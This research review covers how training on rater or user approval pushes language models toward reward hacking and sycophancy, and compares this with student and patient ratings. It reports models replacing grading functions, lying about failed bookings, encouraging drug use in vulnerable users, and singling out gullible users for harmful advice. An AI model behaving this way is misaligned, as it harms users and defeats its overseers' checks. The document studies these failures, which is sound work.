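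| Model and measure | Before | After documents in which Claude cheats | After documents in which it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, cheating | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest model, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku, cheating | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Claude Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Larger models showed bigger increases in reasoning about reward. Training on the documents in which Claude cheats also made Haiku more likely to match a user's politics when answering political questions. In a programming test with a security hole, that version of Haiku tried to replace the grading function in 0.09 per cent of cases, compared with 0.02 per cent for the version trained on neither set of documents.

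Hu and colleagues' documents told the models how Claude behaves, so the models may simply have imitated the character they read about. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments on o3 by using documents that described what graders and users prefer but never how AI models behave. Hu and colleagues call their results preliminary, and one of their models didn't cheat more after reading that Claude cheats. They also used up to 150 million tokens of documents on this one theme.

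Realistic post-training reversed most of the harmful effects. Attempts to replace the grading function fell to about zero after models were trained to imitate good answers, or trained with reinforcement learning to give helpful, honest and harmless ones. Some of the extra sycophancy remained, more often after reinforcement learning than after imitation. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes itself, so its existing tendencies can appear and be rewarded.

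In a further experiment, the researchers first trained models to be helpful. After this training, all of them reasoned very little about reward. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning in an artificial environment that encouraged cheating. All the models learned to cheat more, but those that had been trained on text about Claude cheating reasoned about reward much more often. A developer who tested the models before the reinforcement learning would have seen almost no difference between them.

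*Research note on negated reward hacking* describes later experiments at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that deliberately follow the same sequence. Researchers told a model about exploits, either in documents or in its prompt, and then trained it on coding tasks where those exploits earned reward. The models learned to cheat, and some began to misbehave more widely. Supplying the hint presumably helps the model find the exploit sooner, which fits the idea that knowledge speeds up discovery. The use of hints also suggests that ordinary pretraining hadn't taught these models enough to find the exploits reliably on their own.

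## Training on the approval of users

A model may know a lot about people in general but nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer. Users, however, tell the model about themselves when they describe their problem, inadvertently reveal what they would like to hear and, in products with a memory, leave a record of earlier conversations. Developers also have commercial reasons to train on users' reactions, since a thumbs-up costs nothing to collect and satisfied users come back.

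### Which errors pay with users

Users rate answers without instructions and have a personal stake in them, so they value reassurance in a way that paid annotators don't. Many of their questions, such as whether to apologise to a sister, have no agreed correct answer, and users usually give their rating before they learn how the advice worked out. Errors that are mild among annotators, such as favouring responses that agree with them, may therefore be stronger among users.

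Users' errors also don't have to be common to be worth exploiting. Suppose 2 per cent of users approve of an answer that endorses a bad plan and reject one that warns against it, while everybody else does the opposite. A model that can't tell users apart scores 0.98 by always giving the warning. A model that recognises the 2 per cent can score 1. Endorsing the plan pays with a particular user only if that user is more likely than not to be one of the susceptible ones, and

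odds after seeing a clue = odds before × (how common the clue is among susceptible users / how common it is among others)

Before any clue, the odds that a user is susceptible are 2 to 98, so a single clue makes susceptibility more likely than not only if it is more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among others. Two independent clues are enough if each is slightly more than seven times as common. An annotator who types nothing gives the model no such clues.

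### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model learns to find these opportunities during training. They started with Llama 3 8B, which had already been through safety training, and used language models to play the users and rate the replies. In each round, they trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then used the new model in the next round. The method needs only a rating for each conversation, so it suits thumbs-up data.

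| Scenario | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful urge | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip or a table | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | Replies after the user took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
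| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse extreme views |

In one conversation, a chef with a history of heroin addiction was nervous about a visit from a food critic, and the trained model called a small hit "a great idea". In another, it encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection.

The original model behaved well in nearly all these situations, except for some of the risky-action conversations. Training could reinforce only replies that the model itself wrote, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. This qualifies the earlier point that training rarely finds a rare exploit. A model that would never recommend heroin may sometimes be a little too sympathetic, and if each step from sympathy towards recommending the drug earns more approval, training can gradually teach the model to recommend it.

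Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the users in the first scenario susceptible. The model's prompt included a memory of each user, with signs that the user was gullible or independent. The trained model gave sensible advice to most users and harmful advice to the gullible ones. To illustrate this, the researchers wrote two nearly identical messages from a chef called Mateo, who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The model praised the independent Mateo for facing up to his anger, but told the gullible one that his family and staff were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

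The memory made the gullible users easy to recognise. In follow-up experiments, the model also learned to tell users apart by arbitrary traits, by subtle differences in their first message or by their second message, though sometimes with slightly more difficulty. But half the users in those experiments were gullible, so a clue only had to be slightly more common among them than among other users for endorsement to raise the model's expected reward. If 2 per cent of users are gullible, the clue has to be 49 times as common among them. The follow-ups therefore don't show that subtle clues are enough to single out a small minority.

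The researchers also let trained models reason in a hidden scratchpad. Some of the reasoning looked like deliberate manipulation, but mostly the models justified whatever behavior training had rewarded. This pattern fits a learned habit better than a plan to please the rater, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

### Safeguards that hid the problem

As a safeguard, Williams and colleagues kept training the model on examples of good behaviour from two public safety datasets, which made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data in some runs. This did little to reduce the harmful advice, but it improved the model's results on standard tests. The scores on one test of sycophancy, where lower is better, were as follows.

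| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Before training on user feedback | 0.14 |
| All users susceptible | 0.21 |
| 2% of users susceptible | 0.13 |
| Safety data mixed in | 0.06 |

A developer who relied on this test would have picked the last model as the safest. The test included nothing like the conversations in which the model had learned to misbehave, so it couldn't detect the change.

As another safeguard, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was consistently best. In the booking scenario, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. For example, when a ticket system failed, the model told a film fan that reading subtitles all weekend might be tiring and suggested watching a trailer first. The filter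 missed many replies of this kind. In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the filter removed most of the openly harmful replies, but the model learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained.

### What simulated users can show

These experiments show what an ordinary training method does when some users reward harmful replies. They can't show how many real users would reward them, because the researchers prompted the simulated users to do so. Williams and colleagues answer that a small minority is enough, which is reasonable provided real users give clues as clear as those in the simulated memory.

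They also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to take very harmful actions came from some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. But companion apps may attract more vulnerable people, so these cases don't separate the effect of the training from that of the audience.

Simulated audiences can at least be tested against real ones, as El and Zou (2025) did for sales pitches in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write product pitches, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them. The model then trained on the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

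The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means that the trained model beat the original in 55 per cent of comparisons. Another AI model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false claims.

| Task and model | Gain in approval | Messages with false or misleading claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
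| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

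The trade-off is less tidy than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. The 14 per cent is also a relative increase, from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches, or about three more deceptive pitches in every thousand. With a second simulated audience, whose members were described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric still increased, but false claims in election statements didn't change on average.

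Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. A simulated audience can therefore be a good guide to what people will approve of. But the trained model wrote only three more misleading pitches per thousand, so deception can't account for much of the six-point gain. As in the political persuasion experiments, the false claims look more like a by-product of persuasive writing than the reason it worked.

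### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has reported that it made approval from real users part of the reward when training an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

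OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reporting that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. These included better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

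A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 2 points lower on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.4 points. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the same scores put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2 points.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process didn't include a test for it. The company decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

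The user trial was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. The experts' impressions were the only evidence from a different kind of judgment.

This is the best-documented case of user approval affecting a widely used model, but the published evidence doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and published no comparison with the same update without the thumbs signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood that this was the first time the company had added a reward of this kind, and thought any use of thumbs-up data was risky. OpenAI later said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before each release, and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials went well.

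### A Llama 4 variant for public votes

In the same month, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena, where visitors judge models' answers, under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". The site's operator, LMArena, later said that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta released a different version for the public to download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes its answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena ranked the public version below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

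Meta replied that it experiments with many variants and had optimised this one for chat. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the site's rules didn't expressly forbid customised models, and it was unclear how much difference the customisation made. The fall in rank suggests that it mattered, but the two versions may have differed in more than style.

A developer can also fit a model to voters' preferences without training on their votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site before releasing Llama 4, and reported that a few companies could try several versions and withdraw scores they didn't like. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. If the variants differ in style, choosing the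 highest scorer also favours the style voters like best.

### How people rate advice that takes their side

Votes and clicks rarely show whether advice was good. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared how people rate advice with how it affects them, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of the experiments, people imagined being in a dispute that Reddit users had judged to be their fault, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o secretly instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

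| Effect of the supportive version, compared with the critical one | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Across the experiments, participants rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live conversations, they were 13 per cent more inclined to use the supportive model again. When they wrote about the experience, 7 per cent of those who had talked to the supportive model described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8 per cent for the critical model. Users apparently couldn't tell that a model was taking their side, so they had no reason to rate it lower.

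The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as support. They therefore show that people prefer support to criticism, but a kind but balanced reply might have earned equally high ratings. The real conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so some participants who felt more justified may have been right. The case for calling the higher ratings an error is stronger in the imagined disputes, because the Reddit community had judged the person to be at fault.

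### What the 49 per cent means

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so "49% more often than humans", a figure based on differences in percentage points, not a relative increase. On 3,027 requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time. The table of counts in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues gives rates between 77 and 94 per cent for the models, with an average of 87. That average is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high, whereas a relative increase of 49 per cent would have put the models at 58 per cent.

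These rates include only replies that clearly took a side. That excludes 57 to 86 per cent of each model's replies and 68 per cent of the human ones. Among all replies, models explicitly endorsed the user's action about 25 per cent of the time and people about 12 per cent. Two of the models did so no more often than people. The human replies were top-voted Reddit comments or written by advice columnists, who may be blunter than a friend.

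On average, the models sided with the writer on 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had blamed the writer. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports a range from 18 per cent for Google's Gemini to 79 per cent for Qwen. Models that have all had some form of feedback training can therefore differ widely in how readily they take the user's side.

### Whether sycophancy has fallen

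The preprint's counts can be used to compare two generations of OpenAI's models, GPT-5 and a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Besides the requests for advice, the counts cover about 6,400 statements in which people described harmful or dishonest behaviour, such as forging a signature.

| Replies that explicitly endorsed the user's action | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, among replies that took a side | 91% | 91% |
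| Advice, among all replies | 19% | 39% |
| Harmful behaviour, among replies that took a side | 67% | 57% |
| Harmful behaviour, among all replies | 15% | 4% |

GPT-5 endorsed harmful behaviour much less often than GPT-4o, but it showed no such improvement on ordinary advice. There, it took a side more often than GPT-4o, and when it did, it was just as likely to take the user's side. The version of GPT-4o tested predates the update that OpenAI withdrew, so the comparison doesn't measure OpenAI's progress since that update.

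Cheng and colleagues collected these replies between March and August 2025, so their figures can't show whether the models of late 2026 are less sycophantic. A lower score on a general test wouldn't show this either, because the model that Williams and colleagues trained to exploit 2 per cent of its users scored about the same as it had before that training. A developer would need to test the model on conversations like those it was trained on, including the memories of users that came with them.

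## Teachers rated by students and doctors rated by patients

Nearly all North American colleges ask students to rate their teachers, and health insurers and hospitals survey patients. Like many ChatGPT users, students and patients want help from someone who knows more than they do, so they can't fully judge the help they get. But their ratings are easier to check than ratings of chatbots. Students go on to take exams and harder courses, and patients recover, return to hospital or die, so researchers can compare the ratings with those results. It is harder to establish whether teachers and doctors change what they do to win better ratings.

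### Students' ratings and exam results

Many universities split a large course into sections, each with its own instructor but the same final exam. If students learn more from the instructors they rate highly, the sections with higher ratings should have higher exam averages. A 1981 meta-analysis of 68 such comparisons found a correlation of 0.43 between ratings and exam results and concluded that "students do a pretty good job of distinguishing among teachers". For decades afterwards, research reviews and handbooks for new lecturers repeated the finding.

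Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argue that the finding came from small studies. Most covered only a few sections, many fewer than ten. With five sections, a correlation has to be about 0.88 to be statistically significant, compared with about 0.20 for a hundred. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies that get published will tend to report very large correlations. One study of five sections reported 0.85, averaged over its rating questions, while the largest study, with 190 sections, found 0.04.

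The researchers collected 97 studies and estimated the correlation with and without a correction for this effect. They also looked separately at studies that controlled for students' ability or preparation, since good students may cluster in some sections.

| Studies included | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All 97 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| The 34 that allowed for students' prior ability | 0.16 | −0.06 |

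The last figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Applying the same correction to the 1981 meta-analysis still leaves a correlation of 0.27. But many of the studies in it didn't control for students' prior ability, and even a correlation that size would be a poor basis for deciding whom to promote.

### What happens in the next course

A final exam is also an imperfect measure of teaching, because instructors can prepare students for it without teaching them much that lasts. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) therefore followed students into later courses at the United States Air Force Academy. The academy randomly assigns students to sections of its compulsory courses, apart from spreading women and recruited athletes evenly, so good students can't seek out good professors. Students who had a weak calculus teacher still have to take the next calculus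 course and several engineering courses.

The data cover 10,534 students and 421 instructors. The main results concern introductory calculus, where lenient marking can't explain differences between professors. All sections took the same exams, and the professors split the marking by question, so one marked question 1 for every student and another marked question 2.

Professors had separate effects on their students' results in the introductory course and in the courses that followed. Both effects were small, with a professor one standard deviation better than average raising a student's score by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation. But the professors whose students did well in the introductory course were often not the ones whose students did well later. Less experienced instructors tended to get better results in the introductory course, while the students of senior professors did better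 in later courses.

Professors whose students did better in the introductory calculus course tended to get higher ratings. When Carrell and West ranked the professors on each measure, ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with students' performance in that course and −0.31 with their performance in later courses. The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

The researchers can only speculate about the cause. Every professor saw the exam in advance, so newer instructors may have taught closely to it while experienced ones covered the subject more broadly. Students of the less demanding professors may also have picked up poor study habits.

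The conflict between immediate and lasting results is probably weaker than the ranks suggest. The ranks have a correlation of −0.68, but the variances and covariance in the researchers' main model imply a correlation of only about −0.15, and the covariance isn't statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that ratings fail to identify the professors who help students most in later courses. Higher ratings went with worse later results on all six survey questions the paper reports, although three of these links were only marginally significant.

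These results also suggest caution about the near-zero correlation in the meta-analysis. In a section of 20 students, the average varies by about 22 per cent of a standard deviation because of chance differences in who enrolls, roughly four times as much as it varies with the professor's skill. Even if ratings had a true correlation of 0.36 with skill, their correlation with the exam averages of single sections would be only about 0.08. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that ratings don't predict exam averages well, but weaker evidence that students notice nothing about the teaching. The same calculation implies that one section's exam average is a very noisy measure of a teacher's skill.

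*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014), a second study with random assignment, measured teachers at Bocconi University in Italy by their students' grades in later courses. It also found that the more effective teachers got worse ratings. Teachers made more difference to students than at the academy. A 2011 working paper by Braga and colleagues estimated the average difference in later performance between students of the best and worst teachers at about 43 per cent of a standard deviation.

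Braga and colleagues explain the result with a simple model in which good teachers can get bad ratings, especially where teaching to the test works well, as it does with multiple-choice exams. The model also predicts that more skilled students will judge teachers better. They found that ratings conflicted less with teachers' effectiveness in classes with more high-skilled students, so the problem depends partly on who is rating.

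### The feeling of learning

Students might like an easy course because they want good grades, or because they believe they are learning more. A famous demonstration from the early 1970s seemed to support the second explanation. Researchers introduced an actor as Dr Myron L. Fox, an expert on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and had him give a charming lecture full of contradictions and invented terms. Audiences of psychiatrists, educators and other professionals rated it favourably. Critics soon pointed out that the original study had no ordinary lecture for comparison and did not test what the listeners had learned. The professionals may also have had little reason to be harsh about an entertaining talk outside their field.

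A later laboratory experiment dealt with both objections. Students watched one of two five-minute videos. In one, the speaker was fluent, and in the other she avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. Those who saw the fluent speaker thought they would remember more, but both groups remembered the same amount.

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, found that students' ratings of their own learning and their test scores moved in opposite directions. The study followed 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard, with each course randomly split between two rooms for two class meetings. In one room, an experienced instructor gave a polished lecture and solved sample problems while the students filled in a handout. In the other, students first tried to solve the same problems in small groups, and the instructor then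 gave the same solutions. At the second meeting, the two groups swapped methods. After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a 12-question test, written by someone who hadn't seen the teaching materials.

| Group work compared with the lecture | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Test score | +0.46 |
| Feeling of learning | −0.56 |

The students also rated the teaching in the lectures more highly and were more inclined to want all their physics classes taught that way. The test had no effect on their grades, so their ratings weren't a reward for generous marking. Of the 17 students interviewed, 15 described the group classes as disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. They seem to have taken the effort of working on hard problems as a sign that they weren't learning. Students who knew more physics beforehand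 were somewhat better at judging their own learning.

The experiment lasted only two classes, so it can't show whether students would have changed their minds over a whole semester. Later evidence is mixed. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* (2021) reports that 67.5 per cent of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 per cent in courses with little. But *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (2024), a randomised trial with a similar design to the Harvard experiment, found that medical students felt they had learned more in the interactive sessions. The researchers suggest that these students may have been better judges of their own learning because they already had a bachelor's degree and a year of medical school, though the difference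 in subject matter could also explain the result.

A teacher's fluency therefore misleads students much as a confident tone misleads annotators who check a chatbot's facts. Both groups honestly report a real difference, but it is a difference in delivery rather than in how much students learn or how accurate the chatbot is.

### Whether teachers give students what they like

Student ratings that reward the wrong thing do harm only if teachers respond to them or universities select teachers by them. Universities use these ratings in decisions about hiring, pay and promotion, so they could select for the wrong thing even if no teacher changed their behavior.

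Some evidence suggests that teachers respond too. Deslauriers and colleagues cite research on physics instructors in which one-third of those who tried active teaching went back to lecturing, many of them because students complained. Teachers also blame a lack of time, the amount of material they must cover and weak support from their departments, so student opinion is only one cause. A teacher who gives up group work after complaints may sincerely believe that it failed, so student approval can make teaching worse even when nobody chooses popularity over learning.

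Lenient grading would be a more deliberate way to win approval. *Student Evaluations of Teaching (Mostly) Do Not Measure Teaching Effectiveness*, by Boring, Ottoboni and Stark, used data from a French university where students couldn't choose individual instructors and instructors set interim grades. It concluded that ratings depended more on the grades students expected than on how effective the teaching was. This gives instructors a reason to grade generously, but it doesn't show how many do. Higher expected grades can also come from better teaching. Calculus professors at the Air Force Academy had no freedom to raise grades, yet those whose students scored well still got better ratings, so a link between grades and ratings doesn't prove leniency.

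Telling students about the problem may help. Early in a later physics course, an instructor gave a 20-minute talk about why effortful classes can feel less useful than they are. At the end of the semester, 75 per cent of students said the talk had made them feel more favourably about active learning, though there was no comparison group. Deslauriers and colleagues also recommend an early test, so that students can see how much they have learned instead of taking the teacher's word for it.

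### Satisfied patients and mortality

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known evidence against patient ratings. It used a national survey in which 51,946 American adults rated their doctors on listening, explaining things, showing respect and spending enough time with them, and scored their care from 0 to 10. It compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter, after adjusting for income, insurance, illness and previous use of health care.

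| Outcome | Most satisfied patients, compared with the least satisfied |
|---|---|
| Odds of an emergency department visit in the next year | 8% lower |
| Odds of a hospital admission in the next year | 12% higher |
| Total spending in the next year | 8.8% higher |
| Spending on prescription drugs in the next year | 9.1% higher |
| Risk of death over an average of 3.9 years | 26% higher |

This may be because doctors please patients by giving them unnecessary tests and treatments, which cost money and sometimes cause harm. But the study was observational, and seriously ill people may depend more on their doctors, feel more grateful to them and also be more likely to die. In *Satisfied to Death*, a letter to the same journal, Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) gave several methodological reasons why the result might be spurious.

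Fenton and colleagues had anticipated the point about illness. The most satisfied patients reported better health than the others, and excluding people with both poor health and several chronic diseases made the link with mortality stronger. Some of the same researchers later repeated the analysis with 92,952 people in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019). They counted only deaths within the two years of the survey and added the adjustments in stages.

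| Adjusted for | Odds of death, most satisfied quarter compared with least (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, income and other social factors | 0.91 (0.73 to 1.14) |
| Also patients' reports of their own health | 1.57 (1.25 to 1.98) |
| Also smoking, chronic diseases and use of health care | 1.59 (1.26 to 2.02) |

The link appears only after adjusting for how healthy people say they are. If those reports are accurate, the adjustment is right, and satisfied patients die more often than others in similar health. But some people may give generous answers about both their doctors and their own health. Among patients who call their health "good", those who also praise their doctors may then be sicker than those who don't. In that case, the adjustment would create a link between satisfaction and death that has nothing to do with the quality of care.

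The link also appeared only in women. This is hard to explain if unnecessary treatment is the cause, unless doctors overtreat satisfied women much more than satisfied men. Jerant and colleagues suggest that some characteristic of the more satisfied women may raise their risk. Together, the two studies give little reason to think that pleasing patients causes their deaths, but they are evidence against using satisfaction as a stand-in for good outcomes.

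### Norwegian patients and their new doctors

Random assignment gives firmer evidence in medicine, as it does in teaching. In Norway, every resident has a general practitioner (GP), and when a GP retires or moves away, a computer system randomly reassigns the patients to other local GPs who have room. Ginja, Riise and colleagues (2025), in *Does Your Doctor Matter?*, used these reassignments between 2006 and 2015 to estimate each GP's effect on the two-year survival of patients aged 55 or over. They compared these estimates with patients' ratings of the GPs on a Norwegian website.

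The study found large differences between GPs. Moving a patient from a GP in the bottom quarter to one in the top quarter added about 3.5 months to predicted life expectancy. Better GPs had fewer consultations and didn't give more treatment. Their patients made fewer urgent visits and were less likely to die of diseases that doctors can treat if they find them early.

Patients' ratings were unrelated to this measure. Patients who changed GP by choice, which Norwegians may do twice a year, didn't move towards the better doctors either. They tended to choose doctors who were popular, experienced, female and qualified in a specialism. Lack of contact can't explain this, because patients in the sample saw their GP 7.5 times a year on average.

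The result doesn't prove that patients are poor judges of everything about a doctor. They may care about kindness or short waits, which a measure based on mortality doesn't capture, and people who post ratings online may not be typical patients. Unlike the physics students, the patients didn't prefer the worse option. A patient who chose a doctor by these ratings would be about as likely to survive as one who chose at random.

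### Where patients' ratings agree with outcomes

Other research is more favourable to patients' ratings. Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014) reviewed the literature in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* and found that better patient experience was associated with better adherence to recommended prevention and treatment, better clinical outcomes and better hospital safety. Another review, *Elements of patient satisfaction* (2022), links satisfaction with hospital care and discharge planning to fewer readmissions within 30 days. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes a study in which major surgery at highly rated American hospitals cost Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, $2,698 less per patient over 30 days, mainly because of less care afterwards and fewer readmissions.

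Most of this evidence is observational, and good outcomes can put patients in a better mood. In *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction*, a study of 10,157 American adults, people in better physical and mental health were more satisfied with their care. Well-funded hospitals may also have both pleasant wards and skilled surgeons.

*Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* (Doyle, Graves and Gruber, 2017) comes closer to random assignment by using the fact that ambulance companies tend to favour particular hospitals. It estimates that taking similar patients to a hospital two standard deviations better on a combined quality score reduces deaths and readmissions by about 15 per cent. So at least some of the measures insurers use do identify better hospitals. But the estimate is for the combined score, so it doesn't show how well patients'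 ratings would identify them on their own.

The favourable and unfavourable findings may both be right, because they concern different kinds of care. A patient leaving hospital knows whether a nurse explained which pills to take, and a bad explanation may well bring the patient back within a month. The same patient can't easily tell whether a GP has overlooked an early sign of cancer. In Norway, much of the difference between doctors lay in prevention and early detection, which patients can't easily judge. The same patient's ratings may therefore measure communication fairly well but diagnosis poorly.

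### What doctors do for a good rating

Patients often show doctors what will please them by asking for a particular test, drug or referral, much as bosses in Prendergast's model reveal their opinions to workers. Fenton and colleagues cite studies showing that doctors frequently grant requests for services with little or no medical benefit, and that patients whose requests are granted are more satisfied. Doctors whose pay depended more heavily on satisfaction were also more likely to provide such services, including advanced scans for recent back pain. This directly links the reward to what doctors do, but clinics that tie pay to satisfaction may also differ from others in other ways, so the payment rule may not explain the whole difference.

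Patients can stay satisfied after a doctor refuses a request, provided the doctor takes their worries seriously and explains the decision. This takes a longer appointment, and a doctor with a full waiting room may find it easier to order the scan. Jerant and colleagues warn that paying for higher scores makes doctors focus more on the scores without necessarily improving how they treat patients, and that some doctors may simply agree to requests, including those for opioids.

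Medicare pays American hospitals partly according to their scores on an official patient survey, which used to ask how well staff had controlled the patient's pain. Many doctors feared that this question encouraged them to prescribe too many opioids. In 2016, the agency that runs Medicare decided to stop counting the pain questions towards payment, though it said it knew of no studies linking scores on those questions to prescribing. It later dropped questions about pain from the survey. These changes removed a plausible incentive to overprescribe, but the agency also lost information about whether hospitals were leaving patients in pain.

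### How far the comparison with feedback training goes

These institutions have years of ratings from people with a real stake in the result, which most experiments on language models lack. The ratings show that sincere, experienced people can still be wrong in a consistent direction. Harvard students preferred the class that taught them less, and cadets gave lower ratings to professors whose students later did better. Norwegian patients didn't learn to recognise the best GPs from seven or eight appointments a year, so a developer can't assume that users will correct a chatbot's faults because they use it every day.

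Ratings unrelated to quality don't necessarily reward harm, however. In Norway, ratings had no relationship with survival, so trying to please patients wouldn't have made a doctor more dangerous. Exploitation requires something that raises approval and lowers quality, as the polished physics lecture did. Training a model on approval would therefore do damage in areas where users mistake ease for usefulness. A tutoring model, for example, could earn better ratings by explaining every answer than by making the student work it out.

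These cases are a poor guide to how far a model would adapt to its raters' errors. Teachers and doctors have strong motives besides their ratings, including professional pride, sympathy for their students and patients, and fear of losing their licence. They also change slowly, since a lecturer may see only a few sets of ratings a year and can dismiss them. A training run can score hundreds of thousands of answers and adjust the model after every batch. If physics instructors abandon a better method because of complaints, a model corrected much more often may move further and faster in the same direction. However, a model might be under less pressure to give in. Explaining a refusal takes a doctor ten minutes but takes a model almost no time, and the model will learn to do it if users reward a well-explained refusal as much as agreement.

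Professionals can also know what their raters like. A lecturer who grades leniently to get better ratings is doing something close to playing the training game, while one who drops group work because it seemed to go badly is only responding to feedback. Researchers can't tell the two apart from ratings data, and neither case shows that a model would reason about its raters.

The method may be the most useful thing to borrow. Universities and the Norwegian health service assigned people at random and recorded what happened to them later, which exposed the weakness of ratings. A developer could likewise assign users at random to two versions of a tutoring model and test them a month later without the model's help. If the version with the better ratings produced the worse test results, the developer would know that its users misjudged how well they were being taught, and roughly how much less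 they learned as a result.
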